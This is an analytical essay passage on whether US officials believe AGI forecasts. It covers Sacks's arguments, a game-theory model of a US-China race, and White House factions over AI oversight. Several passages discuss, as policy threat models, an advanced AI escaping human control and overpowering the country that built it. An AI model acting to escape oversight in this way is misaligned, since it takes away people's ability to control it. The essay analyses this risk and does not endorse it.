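He may have changed his mind because the models were clustering, which was the reason he gave. Or he may always have seen AI as a useful tool that the government should promote, and AGI as a separate and alarming thing that he did not expect soon. The August post fits the second explanation well. In it he praised recent progress as "the stuff of great engineering" while mocking "apocalyptic pronouncements". A mid-2025 episode of his podcast, All-In, fits it too. The hosts agreed that the risks were real but had not arrived, although in places they seemed to mean the risk to jobs.

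The second explanation seems slightly more likely because it accounts for both remarks without assuming that Sacks changed his mind. But OpenAI, for one, says that it is working towards AGI, and it is using the same models, chips and data centres that Sacks wanted to promote. Treating AI and AGI as separate is safe only if better AI does not turn into AGI, and Sacks argued in the August post that this was not happening.

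### From the forecasts to the forecasters

In November 2025 Sacks criticised the people who made the forecasts. He appeared on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), in an episode that a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) advertised as exposing the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies. Regulatory capture means that companies bend rules to their own advantage, for example to burden smaller rivals. Sacks then wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced the charge to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She argued that a few wealthy donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, had spent more than $1 billion on the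 risk of human extinction from AI.

Sacks supported this with polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor on Weiss-Blatt's list, replied that it supported thoughtful, nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognised. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not what the donors talk about. He added that some wealthy people's concern about a risk isn't an argument against taking it seriously. The main problem with using the charge as a reason to disbelieve the forecasts is that they could be correct even if Weiss-Blatt is right about all of the funding.

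At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks cited the same polling and argued that pessimism was itself a danger. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, reported that Sacks feared a "fit of pessimism" and worried that America could lose the AI race if the states ended up with 1,200 different AI laws. Someone could hold these views whether or not he expected AGI by 2028, so the Davos remarks are much weaker evidence of disbelief than the August post, in which Sacks made specific claims about how the technology was developing.

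Even the August post is only limited evidence of what the official believed, since an official who wanted light regulation had reason to publish it whatever he privately thought. Other officials' behavior in 2026 is some evidence that disbelief in the administration was sincere. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described officials who had thought fears about AI were greatly overstated but began discussing government reviews of new models after seeing what Anthropic's Mythos could do.

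### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful case against the forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products. They argued that even if AI methods keep improving, adoption proceeds only as fast as people, companies and laws can change. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. They expected the longest delays in medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm, because a system that usually works is not reliable enough for them. They also expected people to keep control of AI, with much of human work shifting to specifying and supervising what it does.

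When Narayanan debated former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo on the podcast Bankless, the host said Narayanan believed AI is like electricity or the internet. Electricity transformed society, so an official who shared this view could expect AI to be transformative but reject the idea that AGI would remake the world within a few years. That official would be aware of the stakes but would think there was time to adjust.

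Like Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, Sacks's post emphasizes prompting, verification and the slow work of making AI useful to businesses. But Narayanan and Kapoor still recommended making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and they wanted governments to reduce their uncertainty by funding research on risks, collecting reports of failures and protecting whistleblowers. An official who says that the situation "could change" has a similar reason to fund ways of detecting a change.

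### The weak points in the August argument

If a rapid takeoff had already happened, one company would probably have pulled away from the others. None had, so Sacks could reasonably conclude that no takeoff had happened by August 2025. But *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, placed the takeoff in 2027. The close race in August 2025 was only weak evidence against that forecast, because a close race was likely that summer whether or not a takeoff was coming in 2027. Suppose its probability was 0.9 if a takeoff was coming and 0.95 if none was. Someone who started out 50% confident that no takeoff was coming should then move only to about 51%. These probabilities are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar result.

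GPT-5 was also a poor measure of how fast frontier models were improving. Altman said that OpenAI was short of chips and chose to make a model that was cheap to run, though it could have built another giant one. Ball, quoted by Zvi, thought that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* answered Sacks by pointing to a graph from the evaluation group METR, which showed that the length of the tasks AI can complete was still growing rapidly.

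Companies can all progress very fast while staying close to one another, and that closeness can hide how much a small lead would matter later. If one company always stays three months behind another, and some measure of their models' ability doubles every year, the leader's score is 2^(3/12), or about 1.2, times the follower's, so the two look close. If AI research then accelerates until the measure doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader's score 2^3, or 8, times the follower's.

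A catastrophe doesn't require a single leader either. The cheap open models that Sacks welcomed also give capable systems to anyone who wants to mount a cyberattack, and rivals in a close race have less time to test what they release. Sacks quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's prediction of a balance of power between "human/AI fusions". That balance protects people only if the humans in those fusions stay in charge. If nobody knows how to control a very capable system, having five companies build one is not obviously safer than having one company do it.

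### How the argument looks in late 2026

Later events supported Sacks's observation about clustering. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Few people in August 2025 would have expected AI to prove this so soon. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes that week. On 2 December Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported.

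The claim that models need heavy prompting and constant checking has held up less well, at least in mathematics. Aaronson also discussed a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Its three human authors wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, which they then verified, simplified and clarified. In November's proof of VP ≠ VNP, software could do much of the verifying. Most businesses have no such software, and Sacks's description still largely holds for them. A survey that PYMNTS reported in July 2026 found that all the wholesale firms and 90% of the retailers it covered let AI agents look up information but not act on it, and that no company allowed them full autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this gap between what AI can do and what companies let it do.

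The argument about a rapid takeoff depends most on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, and Google DeepMind has given conflicting answers. In October 2026 it reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of capability was rising at a steady rate. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). DeepMind may have used different standards in the two statements, since AI can do much of the work on a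 new model without speeding up overall progress. The October report deserves more weight because it contained measurements.

In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab, so the update depends partly on the question that DeepMind's statements leave open. A forecast by people who have long expected a takeoff can't show that Sacks was wrong. But events since August 2025 have persuaded them that they were too cautious, which is the opposite of what he told his readers to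 expect.

Some people who expect superintelligence still think the sceptics are partly right. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it by 2030, but he has argued for a year and a half that AI models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work.

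The August argument's description of the market still holds. Several companies are at the frontier, cheap open models are close behind, and people still direct most of the work. But the argument has largely failed as a reason to dismiss AGI, because AI made extraordinary progress over the next fifteen months while the companies stayed close together.

### What Sacks has said since

Sacks has not withdrawn the argument, but in 2026 he gave other reasons for the same policy. After the release of Kimi K3, he told Axios that the danger lay in "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture", though he also wanted to address risks "in a targeted way". In September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making it safe. Bolt (2026)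 reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks also asked that month why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. When Bill Gates warned in October that AI could kill a billion people, Sacks questioned whether any regulation could work, according to Terzo (2026) in *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim*.

Sacks made his most revealing remarks at the end of October, when he accused Anthropic of rapidly pushing ahead with recursive self-improvement. A Chinese blogger, 历史的进城 (2026), translated them in *萨克斯称Anthropic控制AI节奏呼吁实为RSI不在场证明*. Sacks called an open letter on pacing AI development by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an alibi prepared in case self-improvement ran out of control. He argued that the letter was virtue signalling because Amodei must have known that the whole world would never agree to slow down.

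In August 2025 Sacks treated self-improvement as a premise of the doomers' story that had failed. Fourteen months later he assumed that a leading company was working on it as fast as it could, and he objected to its motives. He may still think that the effort will fail or produce nothing dramatic. But he had said that the situation could change, and when, by his own account, an important part of it did, he kept the same policy. His doubts about the forecasts were probably never his only reason for that policy.

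## The view that officials accept the danger in order to stay ahead of China

An official can believe that AI might escape human control and still refuse to slow its development, for fear that China would then get there first. The argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will decide the balance of power between countries.
2. China will not slow down, whatever the United States does.
3. If the United States paused, China would take the lead.
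4. Chinese dominance would be worse than the risks of developing AI in haste.

If the first premise is false, falling behind China would be only a commercial setback. If the second is false, the two countries could slow down together. The third is false if the American lead is long enough for the US to give up part of it to work on safety. The fourth compares two dangers, so an official who accepts it must have some idea of how likely AI is to escape control and how bad that would be.

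Politicians of both parties say that America must win the AI race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". In his farewell address that January, Biden warned that AI could bring new threats without safeguards, and said that America, not China, must lead its development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects these remarks, argues that talk of an arms race has led politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. But people who see no danger in AI also want to win, so the remarks don't show that anyone had weighed the danger and accepted it.

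### Vance's answer about a pause

On 15 May 2025 the New York Times published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), in which its columnist Ross Douthat asked Daniel Kokotajlo what machine superintelligence would mean for ordinary people. Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, one of the most detailed and alarming AI forecasts. Douthat raised the subject again in an interview with Vice President JD Vance, released the following week. Vance said he had not listened to the Kokotajlo episode but had read the paper.

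Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He asked whether Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China did not.

Vance came closer here than any other senior official has to stating the whole argument. He did not dismiss the possibility of AI getting out of control, and he gave China as the reason a pause might be a mistake even then. But he put the argument as a question and did not estimate either danger.

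Vance also doesn't seem to have believed the paper's timetable, though he had heard the forecasts and could reason about them when asked. Asked about jobs, he told Douthat that new technology usually makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and gave the example of bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines arrived. That history is a poor guide to a world in which AI can do nearly all intellectual work within a few years.

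### The Pentagon's January 2026 memo

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set out its AI strategy in a memo on 9 January 2026. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend. If Hegseth meant the word that way, he made something like the fourth premise official policy. That reading is more natural in a document about AI models, but it is not certain. He did not define the word, and elsewhere in the memo he used "aligned with" to mean consistent with a policy. The sentence also comes from a paragraph about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, so he could have meant imperfect coordination between offices.

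The orders around the sentence show how much risk he was prepared to take:

- The department should be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Hegseth named testing and certification among the policies that can hold projects back.
- Officials must approach trade-offs involving risk "as if we were at war".
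- One project will develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it.

An unreliable model in the kill chain could cause many deaths, but this danger comes from military use of existing products and is quite different from humanity losing control of superintelligence. Hegseth did not mention AGI or superintelligence. He expected AI to redefine military affairs "over the next decade", and referred to adversaries without naming China. The models he wanted within 30 days are ones companies have already released, so his orders would do little to speed up the development of more powerful ones.

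Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that this was the department's third such strategy in four years, so the Pentagon was already in a hurry to adopt AI when Hegseth arrived. His memo is better evidence than a speech because subordinates have to obey it, but it shows a willingness to accept accidents more clearly than a willingness to accept catastrophe.

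### Trump's remarks on the race

On 29 September 2026, the day AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Trump promised to "never stifle" a technology that he said would be bigger than the industrial revolution. He described a global competition with China, with a winner, a loser and no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). He also rejected calls for "guardrails" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

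Here Trump compared AI to the industrial revolution without the "many say" that he added five days later, so this statement is better evidence that he expects AI to be transformative. Earlier that month he had stated the first premise, declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

Trump calls the danger a hoax, so he has not accepted it. The title of Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) implies that he chose between risks, but a person who thinks a risk is imaginary does not see himself as choosing it. The article argues more carefully that by treating technological primacy as a matter of national security, the administration can call any slowdown strategically dangerous. It can do so whether or not anyone in it worries about losing control of AI.

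Trump also said that America was "leading by a lot". If that is true, it weakens the third premise, because a country with a long lead can give up some of it without falling behind.

### The channel for AI incidents

Xi Jinping ended a three-day visit to Washington a few days before these remarks. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November.

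Trump's team was slow to take up AI talks with China. The Biden administration held the last official ones in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the meeting, in Geneva, stalled because one side sent political officials and the other sent technical ones. Jake Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but they "didn't seem particularly interested", he told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026. By then, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments and American officials were quietly exploring new talks, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said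 the talks might cover unexpected behaviour by models, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open models by non-state groups.

Trump did not want to go much further in cooperating with China. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said on 29 September. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, was more willing. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. He added that American laboratories still had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using,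 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

An incident channel doesn't limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other's work. The United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline throughout much of the nuclear arms race. An official who accepts all four premises would want this channel, because a misunderstanding about an AI accident could start a war neither side wanted. The channel is therefore weak evidence against the view that officials are racing, though it suggests that some of them think a serious accident is possible. If the exchange of testing methods goes ahead, it will be more useful, because it could make both countries' models safer without either giving up its position.

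### When racing is the best reply

Game theory can show what an official has to believe for racing to make sense. Suppose that the United States and China must each choose to race or to restrain development, and that the outcomes are worth the following to the United States:

- 6 if both restrain and share the benefits of safer, slower progress
- 10 if it races alone and wins
- −10 if China races alone and wins
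- 0 if both race, with equal chances of winning
- −100 if people lose control of AI, whichever country built it

Suppose also that the chance of losing control is 2% if both countries race, 1% if only one does, and zero if neither does. If only the United States races, its expected payoff is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9. The same calculation gives the other expected payoffs. All these numbers are invented.

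| Payoff to the United States | China races | China restrains |
|---|---|---|
| **United States races** | −2 | 8.9 |
| **United States restrains** | −10.9 | 6 |

The United States does better by racing whether China races (−2 rather than −10.9) or restrains itself (8.9 rather than 6). China has the same payoffs, so both race and get −2, when each could have had 6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an official in this position can regret the race and still be right to join it.

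A larger risk of losing control changes the answer, even if everything else stays the same:

| Risk if both race | Both restrain | Only US races | Only China races | Both race | Best choice for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 8.9 | −10.9 | −2 | Race, whatever China does |
| 10% | 6 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −10 | Do whatever China does |
| 20% | 6 | −1 | −19 | −20 | Restrain, whatever China does |

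Racing is always better below about 7%, and restraint is always better above about 18%, because a country that joins the race then adds more danger than it gains in position. Between these figures, each country wants to match the other, so the result depends on whether each trusts the other to restrain. At 10%, if American officials think that China is as likely to race as to restrain, restraint is worth −4.25 on average and racing is worth −2.75, so they race. They should restrain only if they are more than 75% confident that China will too.

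Verification can provide that confidence, and it can change the answer even when the risk is only 2%. Suppose that the two countries sign a treaty, and that inspectors may catch a cheat early enough for the other side to start racing as well. A country that cheats gets 8.9 if the inspectors miss it and −2 if they don't. If *d* is the chance that they catch it, cheating is a mistake when:

(1 − *d*) × 8.9 + *d* × (−2) < 6

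This is true once *d* is above about 27%. The inspectors don't need to be very good, but they do need to exist.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model, in which one country is ahead and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They too found that countries may be locked into a race, both prefer to stop, or need to trust each other. They also found a fourth case, in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. The pressure to race was greatest when the two countries were nearly level. Two co-authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Even so, the researchers conceded that the conditions for a moratorium currently appear limited.

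An official who favours racing must therefore think that winning matters a great deal, and must also hold at least one of these beliefs:

- The chance of losing control is small.
- Losing control would not be much worse than Chinese dominance. If the worst outcome in the example is −20 instead of −100, racing against a racing rival pays until the risk reaches about 67%.
- China will race anyway, and American restraint would do little to make the world safer.

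Only an official with one of the last two beliefs could accept a large danger for the sake of the race. Vance's remark about enslavement fits those two beliefs, while Trump's statements fit an extreme form of the first. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax and gives America a 90% chance of winning expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 from a race, which is more than the 6 he would get from a treaty that China kept perfectly. His question about cooperating with China, "Why would I want to do anything?", makes sense on those assumptions and doesn't involve accepting any danger.

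### Two meanings of "race"

The example assumes a race with a decisive prize, such as building AGI or superintelligence first and using it to dominate everyone else. People also use "race" for a contest over market share, in which countries compete to sell chips, models and applications to the rest of the world. A country that falls behind in that contest loses money and influence, but it can try to win them back because the contest has no fixed end.

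The difference matters because a smaller prize justifies much less risk. If winning alone is worth 1 in the example, losing to China is worth −1, and loss of control is still worth −100, then racing against a rival that is also racing is the better choice only when the risk is below about 2%. The threshold was 18% when the prize was ten times larger. An official who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can't justify taking that risk for the sake of exports.

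*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) drew a similar distinction at the end of Biden's term. It observed that a government commission on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, but that most of Washington wanted only to preserve a general lead in technology. It argued that such a lead does not require a race to superintelligence. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, as earlier technologies did, rivals can probably keep pace, and being first brings no decisive military advantage.

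The Trump officials who explained what they meant by the race mostly described one without a decisive prize. Krishnan and Sacks both talked about market share. Hegseth described a contest over which armed forces adopt AI faster. Bessent wants a lead so that American companies can defend against Chinese hacking tools. That goal has more to do with security than with sales, but it still doesn't require AGI.

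Trump and Vance are the exceptions. Trump describes a race with no second place, and Vance describes one whose losers end up enslaved. Both sound like races to build something decisive. But Trump has not explained what the winner would build, and politicians often talk about ordinary trade in the same way. Vance was answering a columnist who had just interviewed the author of a superintelligence scenario, so the question may have shaped his answer.

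The view that officials knowingly accept the danger requires them to believe in a race to AGI, because only that race is valuable enough to justify a large risk. The officials who gave details described a different race, which is a serious problem for this view. If they meant what they said, they must have thought the chance of catastrophe was very small, which is closer to disbelieving the forecasts than to accepting a known danger. The two versions of the race also imply opposite policies on selling advanced chips to China, so chip exports are a better guide to what officials believe than their use of the word "race".

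### The case that talk of a race helps to create one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a race between America and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he writes that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. Many people who promote the story of a race with China also benefit from it, through investment and looser regulation.

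*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI has argued against some rules, including rules on copyrighted training material, on the grounds that they would hurt America's chances against China. Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states. They may well believe this, but they would also say it if they only wanted to avoid regulation.

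Talk of a race could cause one if people believe it. Amodei has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and Katzke and Futerman point out that such statements give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. If Chinese leaders respond with a programme of their own, Americans can cite it as proof that they were right. The 10% case in the example works the same way, because each country holds back only if it is confident that the other will, and a president who promises never to slow down destroys China's confidence.

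In their main argument, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' assumption that superintelligence would overpower any rival, including one with nuclear weapons. A rival that saw this coming would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the system was ready. The system could also escape control and overpower the country that built it as easily as any other, or the few people who commanded it might use it to overpower their own country's democratic institutions. A government that understood all this would prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if it expected its rival to. They conclude that the countries face a problem of trust, like the 10% case, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

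They proposed inspections, which they thought feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. This is the weakest part of their argument. In late 2026, the companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to more than a billion people, and can use the same chips and data centres to serve customers and train more powerful models. Inspectors would therefore have to find out what a data centre was being used for as well as where it was.

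These critics disagree about the facts. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks one of the two supposed competitors is barely competing, which would make a unilateral pause fairly safe. Katzke and Futerman analyse a race between two governments that both understand the stakes, in which a unilateral pause could be disastrous. The academic critics are also a small group. Dung is an author of *Against racing to AGI* and of the papers by Rendall and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, so their agreement counts for less than it would if the papers had no author in common.

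### Why slowing down could be unsafe

People who want America to keep developing AI reply that China is competing, whatever the contest is called. When the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues quote the think tank's argument that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

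Alibaba's announcement is good evidence that Westerners aren't the only ones who talk about racing to superintelligence. The success of Kimi K3 in July 2026 also makes the third premise more plausible, since a Chinese company with a model that good could overtake a paused American industry fairly quickly. But the second premise is about whether China would slow down in any circumstances, and a company's ambitions don't establish what its government would agree to. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. According to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), Xi said in September that the technology must develop under human control. That statement committed him to very little, so it is weak evidence of his intentions, just as American promises to win are weak evidence of American intentions.

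The best reply to the critics is that a unilateral American pause might not reduce the risk of losing control. The example assumed that this risk falls by half when America drops out, but someone who thinks Chinese developers are less careful than American ones will reject that assumption. If China racing alone is as dangerous as both countries racing together, a unilateral pause means accepting Chinese dominance without becoming any safer. As long as China races, America then does better to race than to pause, however large the risk is, and only an agreement that both sides keep can improve on that. So a person can consistently think AI is extremely dangerous and oppose a unilateral pause.

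But that person should be eager for an agreement that inspectors could enforce, and Trump has shown little interest in one. They should also want to fund anything that makes AI safer without slowing it much, such as research on controlling advanced systems. In the example, cutting the risk from 10% to 5% while both countries race improves America's payoff from −10 to −5, without any help from China. An official who had knowingly accepted the danger would have more reason to fund such work than one who thought the danger was imaginary.

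## The view that policy follows factions and interests, not a shared belief about AI

In May 2026 David Sacks called Donald Trump at the last minute and talked him out of signing an executive order that would have tightened oversight of new AI models. Officials had spent months on it. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles eventually persuaded Trump to sign a more limited version, according to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. This was evidently the order of 2 June, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

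Bessent and Wiles wanted more oversight and Sacks wanted less, so the June order may not match what any of them believed, even if it reads as moderate worry about frontier models. On the factional view, most AI policy is like this, and it is a mistake to ask what "the government" believes. The idea is old in political science. One approach Graham Allison described in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, was to explain government decisions as the outcome of bargaining among officials who see different problems and want different things.

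A group can lack a consistent belief even if it settles every question by majority vote. Suppose that three officials each favour emergency action only if they think AGI is both near and potentially catastrophic:

| | AGI will arrive before 2029 | AGI could be catastrophic | Emergency action is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
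| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each official is consistent, but a majority accepts each forecast and a majority rejects the action that follows from the two together. The government's actions would therefore suggest that it didn't understand the stakes, even if its officials' answers about the forecasts suggested that it did. Ezra Klein objected to Ben Buchanan that a government that really believed in AGI would have done much more. That reasoning is sound for one person but weaker for a group.

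### The camps in the autumn of 2026

After Sacks's phone call, Bessent and Wiles began meeting almost daily with colleagues who were worried about the lack of safeguards. The Commerce Department manages the voluntary model reviews that they encouraged and has used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Curi reported in October. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), relaying The Atlantic, put commerce secretary Howard Lutnick on the other side. The reported positions were roughly these:

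| Person | Role | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Encourages some oversight; wants tighter limits on chips for China |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Encourages some oversight |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Joined Bessent and Wiles in urging stronger oversight |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Wants Washington to stay out of companies' way; resisted tighter chip limits |
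| Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief | Wary of slowing model development |
| David Sacks | Outside adviser | Opposes a new regulator |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence and AI czar | Has the job of bringing the camps together |

Officials' jobs explain some of these positions, but not Lutnick's. Cairncross's job is to worry about hacking, and Wiles's is to worry about the president's popularity. Lutnick's department, however, would gain power if the government did more testing.

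Lutnick does compete for influence in other ways. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described a struggle between Commerce and Michael Kratsios's White House science office. One source called the science office a shop of "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers. At a G20 meeting in September, Kratsios interviewed Elon Musk by video, and Lutnick remarked that his own guests would come in person. Kratsios told reporters "we're one team", and a White House spokesperson dismissed the story as fake news.

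Some of the conflict began before AI was at issue. Lutnick and Bessent both lobbied Trump for about two weeks after the 2024 election to become Treasury secretary, according to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026).

*Bessent eyed for Trump’s ‘AI czar’* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported on 22 September that Bessent was a frontrunner to become AI czar. Trump chose Clayton instead. Clayton belonged to neither camp, so choosing him gave neither a victory. But he can't simply overrule the two camps. Wiles and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sit on his task force alongside Bessent and Vance, as 欧 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管*.

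Most of this account of the factions comes from anonymous sources, and people in a dispute talk to reporters partly to help their own side. For example, officials who worked on the May order would rather say that Sacks ambushed them than that Trump disliked their work. Axios, The Atlantic and the Wall Street Journal all describe a split, so it is hard to doubt that one exists, but who persuaded whom is less certain.

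### Kupor's defence of having no fixed rules

Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, runs the federal government's personnel office and spent his earlier career in Silicon Valley. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be "to assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it. He argued that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately and have unintended consequences, so he denied that the administration was inattentive. He and other officials think that if outside auditors reported directly to company boards, securities law would put companies under legal pressure comparable to that of traditional regulation.

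Kupor has a point that rules can become outdated. Biden's 2023 order relied on a computing threshold, and a better training method could produce an equally dangerous model below it. But the order told the Commerce Department to keep the threshold up to date. Kupor's argument therefore supports rules that an agency can revise quickly over rules that Congress writes in detail, but it doesn't show that having no rules is better.

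The defence also depends on AI changing very fast. If AI were a normal technology that took decades to spread, a law written in 2026 would still be useful in 2030. Kupor can make this argument without expecting AGI, but he can't consistently also claim that there is plenty of time to adjust.

Kupor accepted part of the factional view. "There's nothing that's not political in this town," he said, and he suggested that the government might divide AI regulation among several agencies. That would let each camp keep some of its authority.

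### Industry money and business ties

Musk put at least $250 million into Trump's 2024 campaign. In 2026 he lobbied against a proposed AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. A draft order to create a self-regulatory body circulated inside the administration that summer, then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The Daily Beast reported that by mid-September Trump had decided against the regulator on the advice of Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It also reported that Sacks had helped write the rules for AI and crypto while keeping financial ties to a venture capital firm with large stakes in both.

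The regulator's defeat is good evidence that executives' access to Trump affects policy, though the June order is evidence that they don't always win. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that much of the industry had counted on Trump's hands-off approach, but that by the end of June his plans for vetting models had left some in the industry wishing for Biden-style regulation.

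The industry doesn't have a single interest either. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, reported in September that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI were calling for the race to slow down. An executive may want everyone to slow down without wanting a regulator, but the claim that Trump follows "the industry" still needs to specify which part of it and on which question.

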